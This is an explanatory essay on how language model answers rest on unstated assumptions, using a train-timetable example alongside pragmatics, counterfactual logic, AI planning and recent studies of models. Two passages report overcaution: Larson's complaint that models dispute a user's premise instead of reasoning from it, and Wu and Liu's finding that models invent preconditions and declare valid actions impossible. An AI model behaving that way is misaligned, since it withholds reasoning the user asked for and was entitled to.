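# Making the unstated assumptions of language model answers inspectable

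## What does an answer assume without saying so?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text; chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The everyday questions people ask these programs leave out much of what an answer depends on. The model fills the gaps with assumptions, which often go unstated in the answer.

Suppose a traveller asks a model, "If I take the 7:40 train on Friday, can I make my ten o'clock meeting?" The train is due at 9:35, and the walk from the station takes 15 minutes. The model answers yes. On those figures, the traveller would arrive at 9:50, ten minutes early.

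That "yes" depends on four assumptions that the traveller didn't mention and the one-word answer leaves out. The 7:40 has to run this Friday, which it may not do if there is a public holiday or a strike. It has to arrive no more than ten minutes late. The meeting has to be within a 15-minute walk of the station. And the timetable that gives the 9:35 arrival has to be current.

A proposition is an unstated assumption if the question does not state it, the answer relies on it, and it could reasonably have been false, which would have changed the answer. These conditions adapt a definition in *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026), which was written for computer code produced by language models. The assumption that the train is on time meets all three. The question does not mention delays, a train that arrives at 9:50 would get the traveller to the door at 10:05, and trains do run 15 minutes late. The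 assumption that the timetable is current also qualifies, though it is easier to overlook. The traveller gave a departure time but no arrival time, so the 9:35 came from somewhere else, and if the operator has since slowed the service so that it arrives at 9:55, the answer becomes no. The answer also relies on 9:35 plus 15 minutes being 9:50, but this is not an assumption in this sense because it could not have been false. Nor is the presence of a buffet car, which is uncertain but does not affect the answer.

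The yes can be correct even if the train is late. If the train is *d* minutes late and the walk takes *w* minutes, the traveller makes the meeting as long as *d* + *w* is at most 25. A 15-minute walk leaves ten minutes for delay, and a 20-minute walk leaves five. The assumptions about the train and the meeting's address are therefore linked, because the delay and the walk share the same 25 minutes. A traveller who checks them one at a time may decide that an eight-minute delay is acceptable and that a 20-minute walk is close enough to 15, and then arrive at 10:03.

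We call an assumption "unstated" if the question doesn't state it, even if the answer does. A model might add "assuming the train is on time", for example, but its answer may not actually depend on that assumption.

### Where the assumptions come from

Some assumptions, which linguists call presuppositions, are carried by the wording. "The 7:40 train on Friday" presupposes that there is such a train, and "my ten o'clock meeting" that there is a meeting at ten. *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) uses the stock example "John has stopped smoking", in which the verb "stop" presupposes that John smoked before. When a question has a false presupposition, neither "yes" nor "no" is an adequate answer. If the operator has withdrawn the 7:40, "no" misleads the traveller almost as much as "yes", because both imply that the train still runs. A good reply corrects the presupposition by saying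 that the train has been withdrawn.

Other assumptions depend on how the model reads a word. On a Wednesday, "Friday" may mean two days away or nine. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a study by two philosophers of how far language models follow human conversational practice, give "I meant next Friday, not this one" as an example of the repairs people make all the time. To "make" a meeting can mean being there when it starts or arriving before it ends. Some words have a single dictionary sense but still need a standard from outside the sentence. In Sterken and Kirkpatrick's example, "John is tall" implies a different height for a five-year-old than for a professional basketball player. A question is underspecified if, given the information available, it has several reasonable readings with different answers, and a model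 that answers such a question without clarifying it has chosen one of those readings.

The remaining assumptions are not tied to any word in the question. Examples are that trains normally run roughly on time, that published timetables are normally in force, and that people who plan to walk from a station are normally going somewhere within walking distance. Each is a default, something taken to hold unless there is reason to think otherwise. Recanati, explaining the work of the philosopher John Searle, distinguishes such background assumptions from presuppositions, which are tied to something in the sentence. In Searle's example, a restaurant customer orders a steak with fried potatoes. He takes it for granted that the waiter will not deliver the meal to his house and that the steak will not arrive encased in concrete. The wording of his order rules out neither, but a restaurant that did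 either would not have carried out the order.

The border between a reading and a default is not sharp. Searle holds that "cut" means the same in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", although stabbing the lawn with a knife would disobey the first order and driving a mower over the cake would disobey the second. One could attribute the difference to the word or to what everybody knows about lawns and cakes. "Make my meeting" is similarly hard to classify. So are the assumptions about the train, since the wording presupposes that there is a 7:40 on Fridays, but it is a default that the train will run this Friday and not be cancelled by a strike. Sorting assumptions is still useful because each kind needs a different remedy. A false presupposition needs correcting, a doubtful reading needs checking with the traveller, and a doubtful default needs checking against the facts.

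### Why people leave so much unsaid

When people talk to each other, leaving assumptions unstated is rarely a fault. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, describes presupposing something as taking it for granted as background information that the participants in a conversation share. A speaker presupposes something only if she also presupposes that the others presuppose it. In the simplest case, the common ground is what everyone in the conversation believes, believes that everyone believes, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates how this differs from merely having the same information. If Betty tells Fred and Barney in separate emails that she will be in town tomorrow, both men know it, but neither can rely on the other knowing it, as he could if she had written to both in one message.

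Common ground also grows without anyone announcing it. Stalnaker imagines Alice saying that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may not have known that she has a sister, but he recognises that she is treating this as shared information, and he normally accepts it without question. Philosophers call this accommodation. The traveller's meeting becomes part of the common ground in the same way.

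The other half of the explanation comes from *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), which treats talk as a cooperative activity in which speakers expect one another to observe certain maxims. Under the maxims of quantity, a contribution should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative. Someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Grice had doubts about the second maxim, since saying too much might merely waste time. But he noted that extra information can raise side issues, and that hearers may think it was included for a particular reason. This second effect matters when a model spells out its assumptions. If the model replies "yes, assuming there is no strike on Friday", the traveller may well conclude that a strike is expected.

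A short answer can convey more than it states. In one of Grice's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats, one person says he is low on gas and another replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply is useful only if the station is open and has fuel to sell, and the driver will set off assuming both. Grice also recognized that maxims can clash. A speaker may be unable to give as much information as the other person needs without claiming something for which he lacks adequate evidence. The model is in this position if it has the timetable but no information about delays on Friday. It can still answer "Yes, if the train is no more than ten minutes late", which claims no more than the timetable supports.

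People leave much of what they mean unsaid in ordinary conversation, as an exercise in the sociologist Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) shows. He asked his students to write down a conversation on the left of a sheet and what the speakers had understood by it on the right. In one, a husband told his wife that Dana had managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. The right-hand column added that Dana was their four-year-old son, that the father was bringing him home from nursery school, and that until that day someone had always had to lift him to reach the meter. In a second exercise, students insisted that friends and acquaintances clarify commonplace remarks, and 23 students reported 25 such encounters. One woman turned hostile when she mentioned a flat tire and was asked what she meant. A friend who said "Hurry or we will be late" was asked what he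 meant by "late", and from what point of view, and he wanted to know what was wrong with the questioner. These excerpts show that demanding full explicitness can itself break the rules of conversation, but not how often people take offence, because Garfinkel presented them as typical and did not count reactions.

### Why no list is complete

Nobody could meet that demand, for two reasons that Recanati takes from Searle's examples. Every utterance has an indefinite number of background assumptions, and stating one brings in more, because the added words rely on further assumptions for their own interpretation. For example, someone who writes down that the train is at most ten minutes late must then say which timetable they mean, and whether the train has arrived when it reaches the platform or when the doors open.

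Searle himself had once held the contrary view. His Principle of Expressibility was that whatever a speaker can mean, a speaker can say. The philosopher Jerrold Katz defended a similar principle and thought that people rely on context chiefly to keep their sentences short. Recanati argues that Searle's principle, taken at face value, conflicts with his later work on the background. The outcome for the traveller is nearly the same on either view, because a full list of assumptions would be unbearably long according to Katz and endless according to the later Searle.

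Somebody therefore has to select which assumptions to list, and the third condition of the definition excludes many of them. Nobody needs to read that the train will not be encased in concrete, because things could not reasonably have been otherwise. What is reasonable depends on the context, meaning the facts, conventions and purposes relative to which someone asks a question and an answer is true. The possibility of a strike is hardly worth mentioning on most Fridays, but it belongs at the top of the list in the week after the drivers have voted for one. A list of assumptions can be good enough for a purpose, but no one can certify it as complete.

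### What a model brings to the question

A colleague would know which city the meeting is in and whether the traveller's boss minds people arriving a few minutes late. A language model's assumptions come from other sources. Sterken and Kirkpatrick outline how a model learns to write by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in large bodies of text. Its default assumptions about trains presumably follow what people have written about trains in general. The training text ends at a date called the training cutoff, so the model has later timetable changes only if someone supplies them or it looks them up. The company that runs a chat service usually places its own instructions before the conversation, in a system prompt that users don't usually see. These instructions can settle an assumption before the traveller types anything.

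Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls these models reasoning systems. The written steps may or may not mention the possibility of a delay. To produce the text, the model's network turns the input into more abstract representations, layer by layer. The numbers it computes along the way are called internal activations. Researchers with access to the network can record and alter these numbers, but a user of a chat service ordinarily sees only the text.

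### What "inspectable" requires

An assumption is inspectable when the reader can see it, check it, change it, and see how that affects the answer. An answer may meet only some of these requirements. "Yes, barring disruption" states an assumption, but the traveller can't easily check it because it doesn't specify how long a delay counts as disruption. "Yes, provided the train is no more than ten minutes late" gives a figure the traveller can compare with the operator's punctuality record.

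If that record shows that the 7:40 is often 20 minutes late on Fridays, the traveller needs a way to change the ten to 20, by typing a correction or editing a field on the screen. The model then has to recalculate the answer: the train arrives at 9:55, the traveller reaches the meeting at 10:10, and the answer becomes no. A standing notice that journey times may vary gives the traveller nothing to replace, and it would apply equally to a yes or a no.

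## What does a "what if" question hold fixed?

When the traveller changes the delay from 10 minutes to 20, the walk still takes 15 minutes and the meeting still starts at ten o'clock. Nobody says that these stay the same, but the new answer depends on both. Every "what if" question introduces a supposition and leaves the listener to decide which other facts stay the same. Two listeners who decide differently can give opposite answers without either making a mistake.

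### Goodman's match

The philosopher Nelson Goodman set out the difficulty in 1947. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true of an ordinary match in its box, but only because of conditions the sentence doesn't mention: the match is dry, there is oxygen, the wind is light enough, and the friction would produce enough heat to set off the chemicals in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) lists these conditions and leaves the list open-ended. If we also suppose that the room contains no oxygen, the sentence becomes false. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, meaning that adding a premise can remove a conclusion. Defaults such as "trains normally run on time" behave the same way.

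When people ask what would have happened if they had struck a dry match, they hold its dryness fixed and give up the fact that it did not light. Each fact is compatible with the striking when taken alone, so compatibility with the supposition cannot settle which one to keep. If they instead kept the failure to light, along with the oxygen and the sound construction of the match, the laws of chemistry would imply that the match was wet. The sentence "If I had struck this match, it would have been wet" would then be true, which nobody accepts.

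Goodman calls the missing condition cotenability. A background fact is cotenable with a supposition if it would not have been false had the supposition been true. The dryness of the match passes this test, because striking a match does not wet it. The failure to light does not pass, because a dry match lights when someone strikes it. These verdicts are right, but the test is itself a "what if" question, so answering it requires another judgement of cotenability, which raises another "what if" question, and so on without end.

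In a variant from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is making sure that no fire starts and will strike the match only if it is wet. The match is still dry and there is still plenty of oxygen, yet "if this person had struck the match, it would have lit" now seems false. The difference is that another conditional is now true, "if this person had struck the match, it would have been wet". A list of the physical conditions around the match would not include this conditional.

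### The train with and without the strike

The traveller's question has the same gap. Suppose the drivers will strike on Friday, and the operator plans to run the 7:40 with a relief crew over a slower line, so it will arrive at 10:15 instead of 9:35. On Thursday evening the traveller asks, "If I took the 7:40, would I make a ten o'clock meeting?"

If we keep the strike, the train arrives at 10:15 and the traveller reaches the door at 10:30, so the answer is no. If we drop the strike, the train arrives at 9:35 and the traveller reaches the door at 9:50, so the answer is yes. Both calculations use the same walk and meeting time.

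Which answer is useful depends on why the traveller is asking. Someone with a meeting the next morning needs an answer that takes the strike into account, while someone thinking of moving to the town and commuting from next year needs one that leaves it out, and both could ask in the same words. The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated this with two sentences about the Korean War, "If Caesar had been in charge, he would have used the atom bomb" and "If Caesar had been in charge, he would have used catapults." The first holds fixed the weapons of 1950, and the second holds fixed Caesar's own. Quine concluded that the speaker's imagination and purpose decide such cases, not the state of the world. The philosopher David Lewis drew the milder conclusion that such sentences are true or false relative to a context, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all contemporary accounts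 include some version of this idea. A model can serve both travellers by replying, "Normally yes, but not this Friday, because of the strike."

If the strike cancels the 7:40 altogether, the strike is no longer cotenable with taking that train, because the two can't both happen. If a model still answers yes, its answer rests on the unstated assumption that there is no strike.

### Rules for choosing the background

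Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have proposed rules for deciding what to keep. In 1929 Frank Ramsey proposed what is now called the Ramsey test, in which you add the supposition to your beliefs and see whether the consequence follows. Stalnaker extended the test to suppositions that contradict something you already believe, where you also give up other beliefs, but only as many as consistency requires. The background is therefore whatever the person answering believes. They will keep Friday's strike only if they have heard about it, and otherwise they will say yes to the traveller in good faith.

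The test works well for "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." Anyone who knows that Kennedy was assassinated keeps that fact, supposes that Oswald was not the killer, and infers that someone else was. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" implies instead that a second assassin was ready, or that Kennedy's death was bound to happen. To assess it, we go back to the moment before the shots, remove Oswald's act, and ask what would have happened, so we no longer hold the assassination fixed. If Oswald acted alone and nobody else was planning an attack, the "didn't" sentence is true and the "hadn't" sentence is false.

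A colleague who sees the traveller walk into the meeting can say, "If you didn't take the 7:40, someone gave you a lift." The colleague is holding the arrival fixed and inferring what must explain it. "If you hadn't taken the 7:40, someone would have given you a lift" does not hold the arrival fixed, so it is false if the traveller would have missed the meeting. Grammarians call the "didn't" form indicative and the "hadn't" form subjunctive. The indicative sounds wrong once the speaker has ruled the supposition out, as in "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced." A model that rewords a user's "if it had" as "if it did" may therefore change which facts it holds fixed.

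For the "had" form, the best-known rule is the closest-world account that Stalnaker and Lewis developed around 1970. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. "If *p* had been the case, *q* would have been" is true when *q* holds in all the *p*-worlds (worlds where *p* holds) that are most similar to the actual one. A selection function *f* takes the actual world *w* and the supposition *p* and returns this set of closest *p*-worlds, *f*(*w*, *p*). On this account, the match would have lit if I had struck it, because the closest worlds in which I strike it contain oxygen. Worlds in which I strike it without oxygen and it stays unlit are further away.

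Stalnaker's function returns at most one world, while Lewis allows ties. The difference matters for another of Quine's examples, "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots", where both composers could have been Italian or both French. If these possibilities are equally close, Lewis counts neither "Bizet would have been Italian" nor "Bizet would not have been Italian" as true. In Stalnaker's logic, one or the other must hold.

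It is harder to say what "similar" means. Lewis first proposed the ordinary notion of overall similarity, and Kit Fine replied in 1975 with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." This sentence is plausibly true, but overall similarity makes it false, because a world where an electrical fault stops the launch is much more like ours than a world where the holocaust happens. In 1979 Lewis answered by ranking the criteria for similarity. The most important is avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, followed by matching the actual facts exactly over as long a stretch as possible, and then avoiding small violations. An approximate match counts for little or nothing. The electrical fault is a small violation that achieves only an approximate match, so the world with the holocaust counts as closer to ours.

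Yet people sometimes hold particular later facts fixed. Suppose you decline to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" seems true, but only if we hold the result of the later toss fixed. Lewis's ranking gives no reason to do so, and Lewis admitted that he did not know why some cases came out differently from others.

The linguist Angelika Kratzer thought the similarity theory "just doesn't say enough", though she didn't think it was false. She splits the background into two parts, both supplied by context. The modal base is a set of facts that stay fixed, and the ordering source is a set of standards for ranking the remaining possibilities. The standards might concern what is normal, what the law requires, or how closely a possibility matches the actual facts. An if-clause adds its supposition to the modal base. The conditional is true if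 the consequence holds in all the highest-ranked possibilities that fit the enlarged base.

In the traveller's case, suppose the ordering source is that trains keep to the published timetable. If the modal base includes the strike and the diversion, the train arrives at 10:15 in every world that fits the base, so the timetable has no effect and the answer is no. If the modal base leaves out the strike and the diversion, the train arrives at 9:35 in the highest-ranked worlds, and the answer is yes. Kratzer's analysis is useful because it separates the facts someone can look up, such as the strike, from the standards of normality someone has chosen. It adds no new logic, since Lewis proved that an early version was a special case of the closest-world account. Kratzer relies on context to supply the modal base and the ordering source, though some computer scientists have tried to write the context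 into the formula itself.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses causes in place of similarity. A causal model consists of variables and equations, with each equation giving the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. Let *T* be 1 if the traveller takes the 7:40, *K* be 1 if there is a strike, and *M* be 1 if the traveller makes the meeting. With the rest of the timetable as before, the equation is

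*M* := *T* ∧ ¬*K*

which means that the traveller makes the meeting if they take the train and there is no strike. The sign := shows the direction of dependence: *T* and *K* determine *M*, and *M* determines neither of them. Suppose the strike goes ahead and the traveller stays at home, so that *K* = 1, *T* = 0 and *M* = 0. To find out what would have happened if they had taken the train, one disconnects *T* from its usual causes, sets it to 1 and recalculates whatever depends on it. This is an intervention. The strike does not depend on the traveller, so *K* is still 1, *M* is still 0, and the answer is no. To get a yes, one would have to set *K* to 0 as well, and that amounts to asking a different question.

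Disconnecting *T* matters if the traveller stayed at home because of the strike. News that they had taken the train after all would then be evidence that the strike was off, and someone reasoning from that evidence would answer yes. An intervention blocks this inference by removing the link between the strike and the decision. Pearl's rule also explains why the coin toss stays as it was, since the bet has no effect on it.

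In 2005, Eric Hiddleston found a case that Pearl's rule gets wrong. Lighting a cannon causes a flash and a bang, but nobody has lit it. "If there had been a flash, there would have been a bang" sounds true, because a flash would mean that someone had lit the cannon. Under the rule, an intervention produces the flash without lighting the cannon, so there is no bang. Questions about trains can invite the same reasoning from effect to cause. If asked whether the 8:10 would also have been on time on the day of the strike had the 7:40 arrived on time at 9:35, many people would infer that there was no strike and say yes. Intervening only on the 7:40 leaves the strike in place, so the 8:10 would still be late. Pearl's rule works better for questions about what an action would achieve than for questions about what an event would indicate.

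None of these rules has become standard. To apply any of them, a model needs something the question rarely provides: the traveller's beliefs, a measure of similarity, Kratzer's two sets or a diagram of causes.

### How models read conditionals

Two studies from 2026 compared language models with people on conditionals. Both came close to testing which background facts a model holds fixed, but neither did so directly.

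*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines presuppositions in the second half of a conditional. Someone who hears "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" will conclude that there is a sister, whether or not John flies. "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" is less clear. The hearer may treat the wetsuit as part of the fixed background and conclude that John has one, or may conclude only that he has one if he is a diver.

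The researchers took 30 propositions, such as that someone has a guitar or a sister, and paired each with a relevant, a somewhat relevant and an irrelevant supposition, making 90 sentences. They asked 120 native English speakers to rate from 0 to 7 how likely the person was to have the thing in question. One group saw only the sentences, and another also saw a line of context, such as that the person was from Toronto. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) did both versions.

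People gave lower ratings when the supposition was irrelevant, especially when the thing was uncommon. Adding the line of context barely changed their average for the clearest cases (5.34 without it and 5.38 with it), but it led them to use probability and relevance more consistently. GPT-5 and Gemini gave higher ratings when the supposition was irrelevant. Without context, GPT-5's average rose from 5.83 for relevant suppositions to 6.53 for irrelevant ones, and Gemini's rose from 6.60 to 6.93. Qwen's ranking of the sentences was closest to the human ranking, but the correlation was weak (0.25 without context and 0.38 with it). GPT-5's ranking did not correlate significantly with the human ranking in either condition.

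Azin and colleagues treat the distance from human ratings as a shortcoming. They point out that GPT-5 gave a 6 both to the scuba diver sentence and to "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit", so its ratings apparently didn't depend on whether the supposition made a wetsuit more likely. But the theory behind their study partly supports GPT-5's rating of the coffee sentence, because it predicts a high rating where people tended to give low ones. Under the theory, a hearer who finds the supposition irrelevant takes the presupposition to be true in general. The instructions also said to assume the speaker was honest and reliable, and a reliable speaker who mentions Sara's wetsuit presumably knows she has one.

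The study also had another model, Claude Haiku 4, check the models' written reasoning against 52 yes-or-no questions based on linguistic theory, or 59 when there was context. With context, GPT-5 and Gemini met just over 60% of the criteria and the two small models about 40%. Qwen, whose rankings were the most human-like, had the lowest score. According to the paper's text, context generally improved these scores, but its figures show the totals falling by 7 to 12 points for all four models. Some of that fall comes from the extra questions, which asked about the use of context, because no model scored much above 30% on them. Two linguistics students who checked a sample agreed with Claude Haiku 4 on 79% of its judgements, so small differences between models mean little.

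The other study had models choose between reading conditionals as logic textbooks do and as people do. In the truth table of elementary logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. By that table, "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" is true simply because she is dead. People usually read more into a conditional. They take "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" to also mean that you won't get the money unless you mow the lawn, which linguists call a "perfected" reading. But in "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", which linguists call a "biscuit conditional", the pizza is there whether or not you're hungry.

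Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models and 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In the critical items, the supposition was false. In one, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but nobody had mowed it. The question was whether, going by what Mary said, Paul got the money, and the expected answer was no. For the biscuit conditional about pizza, the expected answer was yes even though John was not hungry. People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time for conditionals like Mary's, but only 57% of the time for biscuit conditionals.

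The models did much worse on these items, although they matched people on control items in which the supposition was true. Twelve of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed the truth table closely. Eight others treated every conditional as "if and only if", which was right for the lawn example but wrong for the pizza one. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the eight, scored 97% on the lawn type and 17% on the biscuit type. It made no significant difference whether a model was open or proprietary, what architecture it had, or whether it was trained for reasoning. The researchers ran the tests in October and November 2025, so the results exclude models released since.

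The expected answers also depend on unstated assumptions. "No" for the lawn assumes that Paul had no other way of earning the €50, and "yes" for the pizza assumes that John's appetite has no effect on what is in the oven. A respondent who says that Mary's sentence doesn't settle whether Paul got the money is logically right but does not give the expected answer. The low scores of the twelve models are therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning. The eight "if and only if" models are more worrying for anyone who asks "what if" questions, because they apply the same background assumption to every sentence, whether or not it fits.

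### Disputing the supposition

A model can also fail by refusing to suppose what the user asks it to. In *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, Larson distinguishes asking whether to accept a claim from asking what follows if we accept it. When a physician says that a biopsy has confirmed a skin cancer, people go on to discuss treatment and prognosis. Larson argues that models often go back to asking whether there really was a diagnosis, and blames training that rewards caution.

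The evidence for this is weak, because the essay is an undated opinion piece that names no models and counts no cases. It shows that one attentive user finds the habit common enough to complain about, but not how common the habit is or whether training causes it.

Some objections to a premise are useful, which would complicate any attempt to count the bad ones. For example, it is useful to correct the false presupposition in "When did the drivers call off the strike?" But if the traveller asks, "What if the drivers called off the strike?", the same correction doesn't help, because the traveller already knows the strike is on and has asked the model to set that fact aside. The model can mention in half a sentence that the strike is still planned, but it then has to answer the question.

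## What does a plan take for granted?

Each step of a plan depends on the answer to a "what if" question. If someone asks how to get to a ten o'clock meeting, the step "take the 7:40" relies on a prediction that the train will get them to the city in time. Since the 1960s, researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to write such predictions in a form that a program can reason with. They found that they could not list everything an action needs, that describing what an action leaves unchanged took far too many sentences, and that indirect effects were easy to miss.

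### The rowboat, the telephone and the blocks

A precondition is something that must hold for an action to have its intended effect. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, illustrated it with an old puzzle in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of a longer paper. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a listener who suggests crossing by a bridge upstream or by helicopter, and then objects that the boat may have no oars or that a sea monster may swallow it. A rule for using rowboats could require oars, but then it should also require that they are unbroken and fit the rowlocks, and someone can always think of another condition. McCarthy's remedy,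 circumscription, was to presume that nothing prevents the crossing except what follows from the known facts.

The frame problem is how to say what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, after trying to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by telephone. They had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. People assume this without being told, but it does not follow from a description of looking up numbers. If there are 50 actions and 100 facts, and each action changes only a few of the facts, a complete description needs nearly 5,000 such statements.

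The ramification problem is how to capture an action's indirect effects. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025), a study of how language models reason about actions, gives an example with toy blocks. A robot moves a block from the top of another block to the table. Nothing stands on the lower block now, although the robot never touched it.

### "Take the 7:40" in a planning language

Programs called planners search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Many of them use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes an action by its preconditions and its effects. "Take the 7:40" might look like this, with `?p` standing for the passenger:

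```
(:action take-the-740
  :parameters (?p)
  :precondition (and (at ?p home-station)
                     (has-ticket ?p))
  :effect (and (at ?p city-station)
               (not (at ?p home-station))))
```

The planner may use this action whenever the passenger is at the home station with a ticket. Afterwards the passenger is at the city station and no longer at the home station. Every fact that the action's effects don't mention stays the same. This rule deals with the frame problem, because nobody has to write that the meeting still starts at ten.

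The description leaves out the preconditions that the 7:40 runs this Friday, that the ticket is valid on it, and that there is room on board. It also doesn't include time, so the planner can't distinguish an arrival at 9:35 from one at 10:15. And it leaves out an indirect effect of the journey, which is that the traveller's laptop moves too. If the laptop has its own location in the description, the planner still places it at the home station when the traveller reaches the city.

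Suppose someone adds the missing condition about the strike, but the description of the starting state doesn't say whether there is a strike or whether the 7:40 is running. The result then depends on how the precondition is worded, because planners usually treat any fact missing from that description as false (the closed-world assumption). With the precondition "there is no strike on Friday", the planner produces a plan. With "the 7:40 is running on Friday", it finds none, even though the traveller knows equally little in both cases.

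### Reiter's answer to the frame problem

Logicians wanted to derive what stays the same instead of building it into a planner's rules. An obvious approach was to adopt the default that facts persist unless something changes them, but early versions ran into the Yale shooting problem, in which the logic also allowed a loaded gun to become unloaded while nobody touched it. Raymond Reiter's successor state axiom, published in 1991, became the standard solution. It gives one formula for each changeable fact and covers every action at once. For the traveller's ticket, it might be

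*HasTicket*(*do*(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = *buy* ∨ (*HasTicket*(*s*) ∧ *a* ≠ *refund*)

Here *s* is a situation, and *do*(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in *s*. The formula means that the traveller has a ticket after an action if and only if either the action was buying one, or they already had one and the action was not getting a refund. Checking the timetable is neither buying a ticket nor getting a refund, so the traveller has a ticket afterwards if and only if they had one before. For 100 facts, 100 such formulas replace the nearly 5,000 sentences.

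The saving comes from "only if", which implies that buying is the only way to gain a ticket and a refund is the only way to lose one. Without this closed list of causes, checking the timetable might affect the ticket, and nobody could prove that the traveller still has it. But if the traveller drops the ticket on the platform, the formula wrongly implies that they still have it, because dropping is not on the list. Someone can add dropping, then theft, then damage in the wash. The list also has to include indirect causes, so the formula for the laptop's location must mention its owner's train journeys.

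An action's preconditions also need a closed list. Reiter's method gives each action its own formula. For example, a formula might state that taking the 7:40 is possible if and only if the traveller is at the station and has a ticket. The "if" half means that nothing else can prevent the traveller from taking the train. McCarthy's difficult listener would reject that at once, so the qualification problem remains.

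### Language models in toy worlds

In Wu and Liu's method, a language model tracks how actions change the state, without using a planner. The model extracts the starting state, the actions and the question from a text. It then receives the actions one at a time, each with a plain English description of what it requires and does. For each action, the model checks whether the preconditions hold and writes out the new state. It answers the question from the last state. Wu and Liu tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

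The step-by-step method often helped. In a domain about satellites, GPT-4o's accuracy in judging whether actions could be carried out rose from 76% to 95%. But in a domain called Visitall, its accuracy in tracking the full state fell from 80% to 53%. Wu and Liu suspect that the long list of connections between places in the starting state overloaded the models. If so, writing down every background fact can also lower accuracy. They also found and corrected labelling errors in that benchmark but could not check all of it, so small differences are weak evidence.

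Wu and Liu recognised all three classical problems in the wrong answers. Models sometimes changed the state of objects that an action had nothing to do with, or failed to update objects that it did affect. In the blocks example, a model recorded that the block on the table was clear but missed that the block that had been under it was now clear too. Models also sometimes failed to recognise that an action's preconditions were already satisfied, or invented extra preconditions and declared a valid action impossible. GPT-4o-mini invented preconditions especially often, though Wu and Liu give no counts for any of these errors.

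An invented precondition is clearly an error in the toy world only because the world's list of preconditions is defined as complete. The traveller's plan has no such list, and a model that adds "if the 7:40 is running this Friday" fills a real gap in it.

Bachner and Gamliel (2025) use this tendency in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, a project report on simulated robots. An ordinary planner tries to solve each problem first. If it finds a plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviews the plan for common-sense omissions. If the planner finds no plan, Claude looks for what is missing from the description of the actions.

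In one test, a robot had to heat a bowl of soup, but the researchers had deleted the action that starts the microwave. The planner's only output was that it could not solve the problem. The model identified the missing action, proposed a replacement, and wrote a new plan. In that plan, the robot opens the door, puts the soup in, turns the microwave on, and closes the door only after taking the soup out. Bachner and Gamliel call the plan correct, but an ordinary microwave will not run with its door open. In another test, a robot had to fetch a beer from the fridge and open it. The planners did this in seven steps and left the fridge open, because the goal did not require it to be closed. The model added an eighth step to close it. These single cases show that a model can find a gap in a plan and that its repair can contain another, but not how often either happens.

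### Assuming the map or exploring it

A planner that lacks a fact can assume it or go and find out. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared the two in a game with nine rooms. The model had its own location and that of a coin, but no map of how the rooms connected. In the version they call aggressive, the researchers prompted the model to infer whatever was missing and plan all the way to the coin. In the conservative version, they prompted it to assume nothing and plan only as far as its observations allowed. They ran 100 such problems with Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

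Nearly every run in which the model wrote the moves itself eventually reached the coin. The models told to assume made 2.6 to 3.1 failed attempts per problem, each ending when the simulator rejected a move, while those told not to assume made fewer than 0.1. Assuming reduced the number of calls to the model only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.5 per problem down to 3.6 to 4.1. When the models told to assume also received statistics about the maps, such as that room 3 lay directly west of room 8 in 83% of cases, their failed attempts fell to about 1.5 per problem and their calls to about 2.5.

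These prompts told the models whether to assume, so the comparison does not show what models do unprompted. A third prompt comes closer because it let the models choose between exploring and inferring what was missing. When the statistics were available, models given this choice made 1.3 to 1.5 failed attempts, almost as many as those told to assume. Without the statistics, DeepSeek made about 1.1, Qwen about 1.2 and Gemini 2.2. These models therefore seem to stop checking once they have a plausible-looking number.

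In other runs, the model wrote a PDDL file and a conventional planner worked out the moves. Anyone can open such a file and read the connections it lists, but can't tell which ones the model assumed and which it observed. PDDL as used here has no way to write "83%", so a likely connection goes into the file as a plain fact. Huang and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on the statistics, especially the high percentages. When Gemini had the statistics, its files more often contradicted facts it already had (0.79 failures per problem, up from 0.47), in some cases because it put back a likely connection that it had already observed to be absent.

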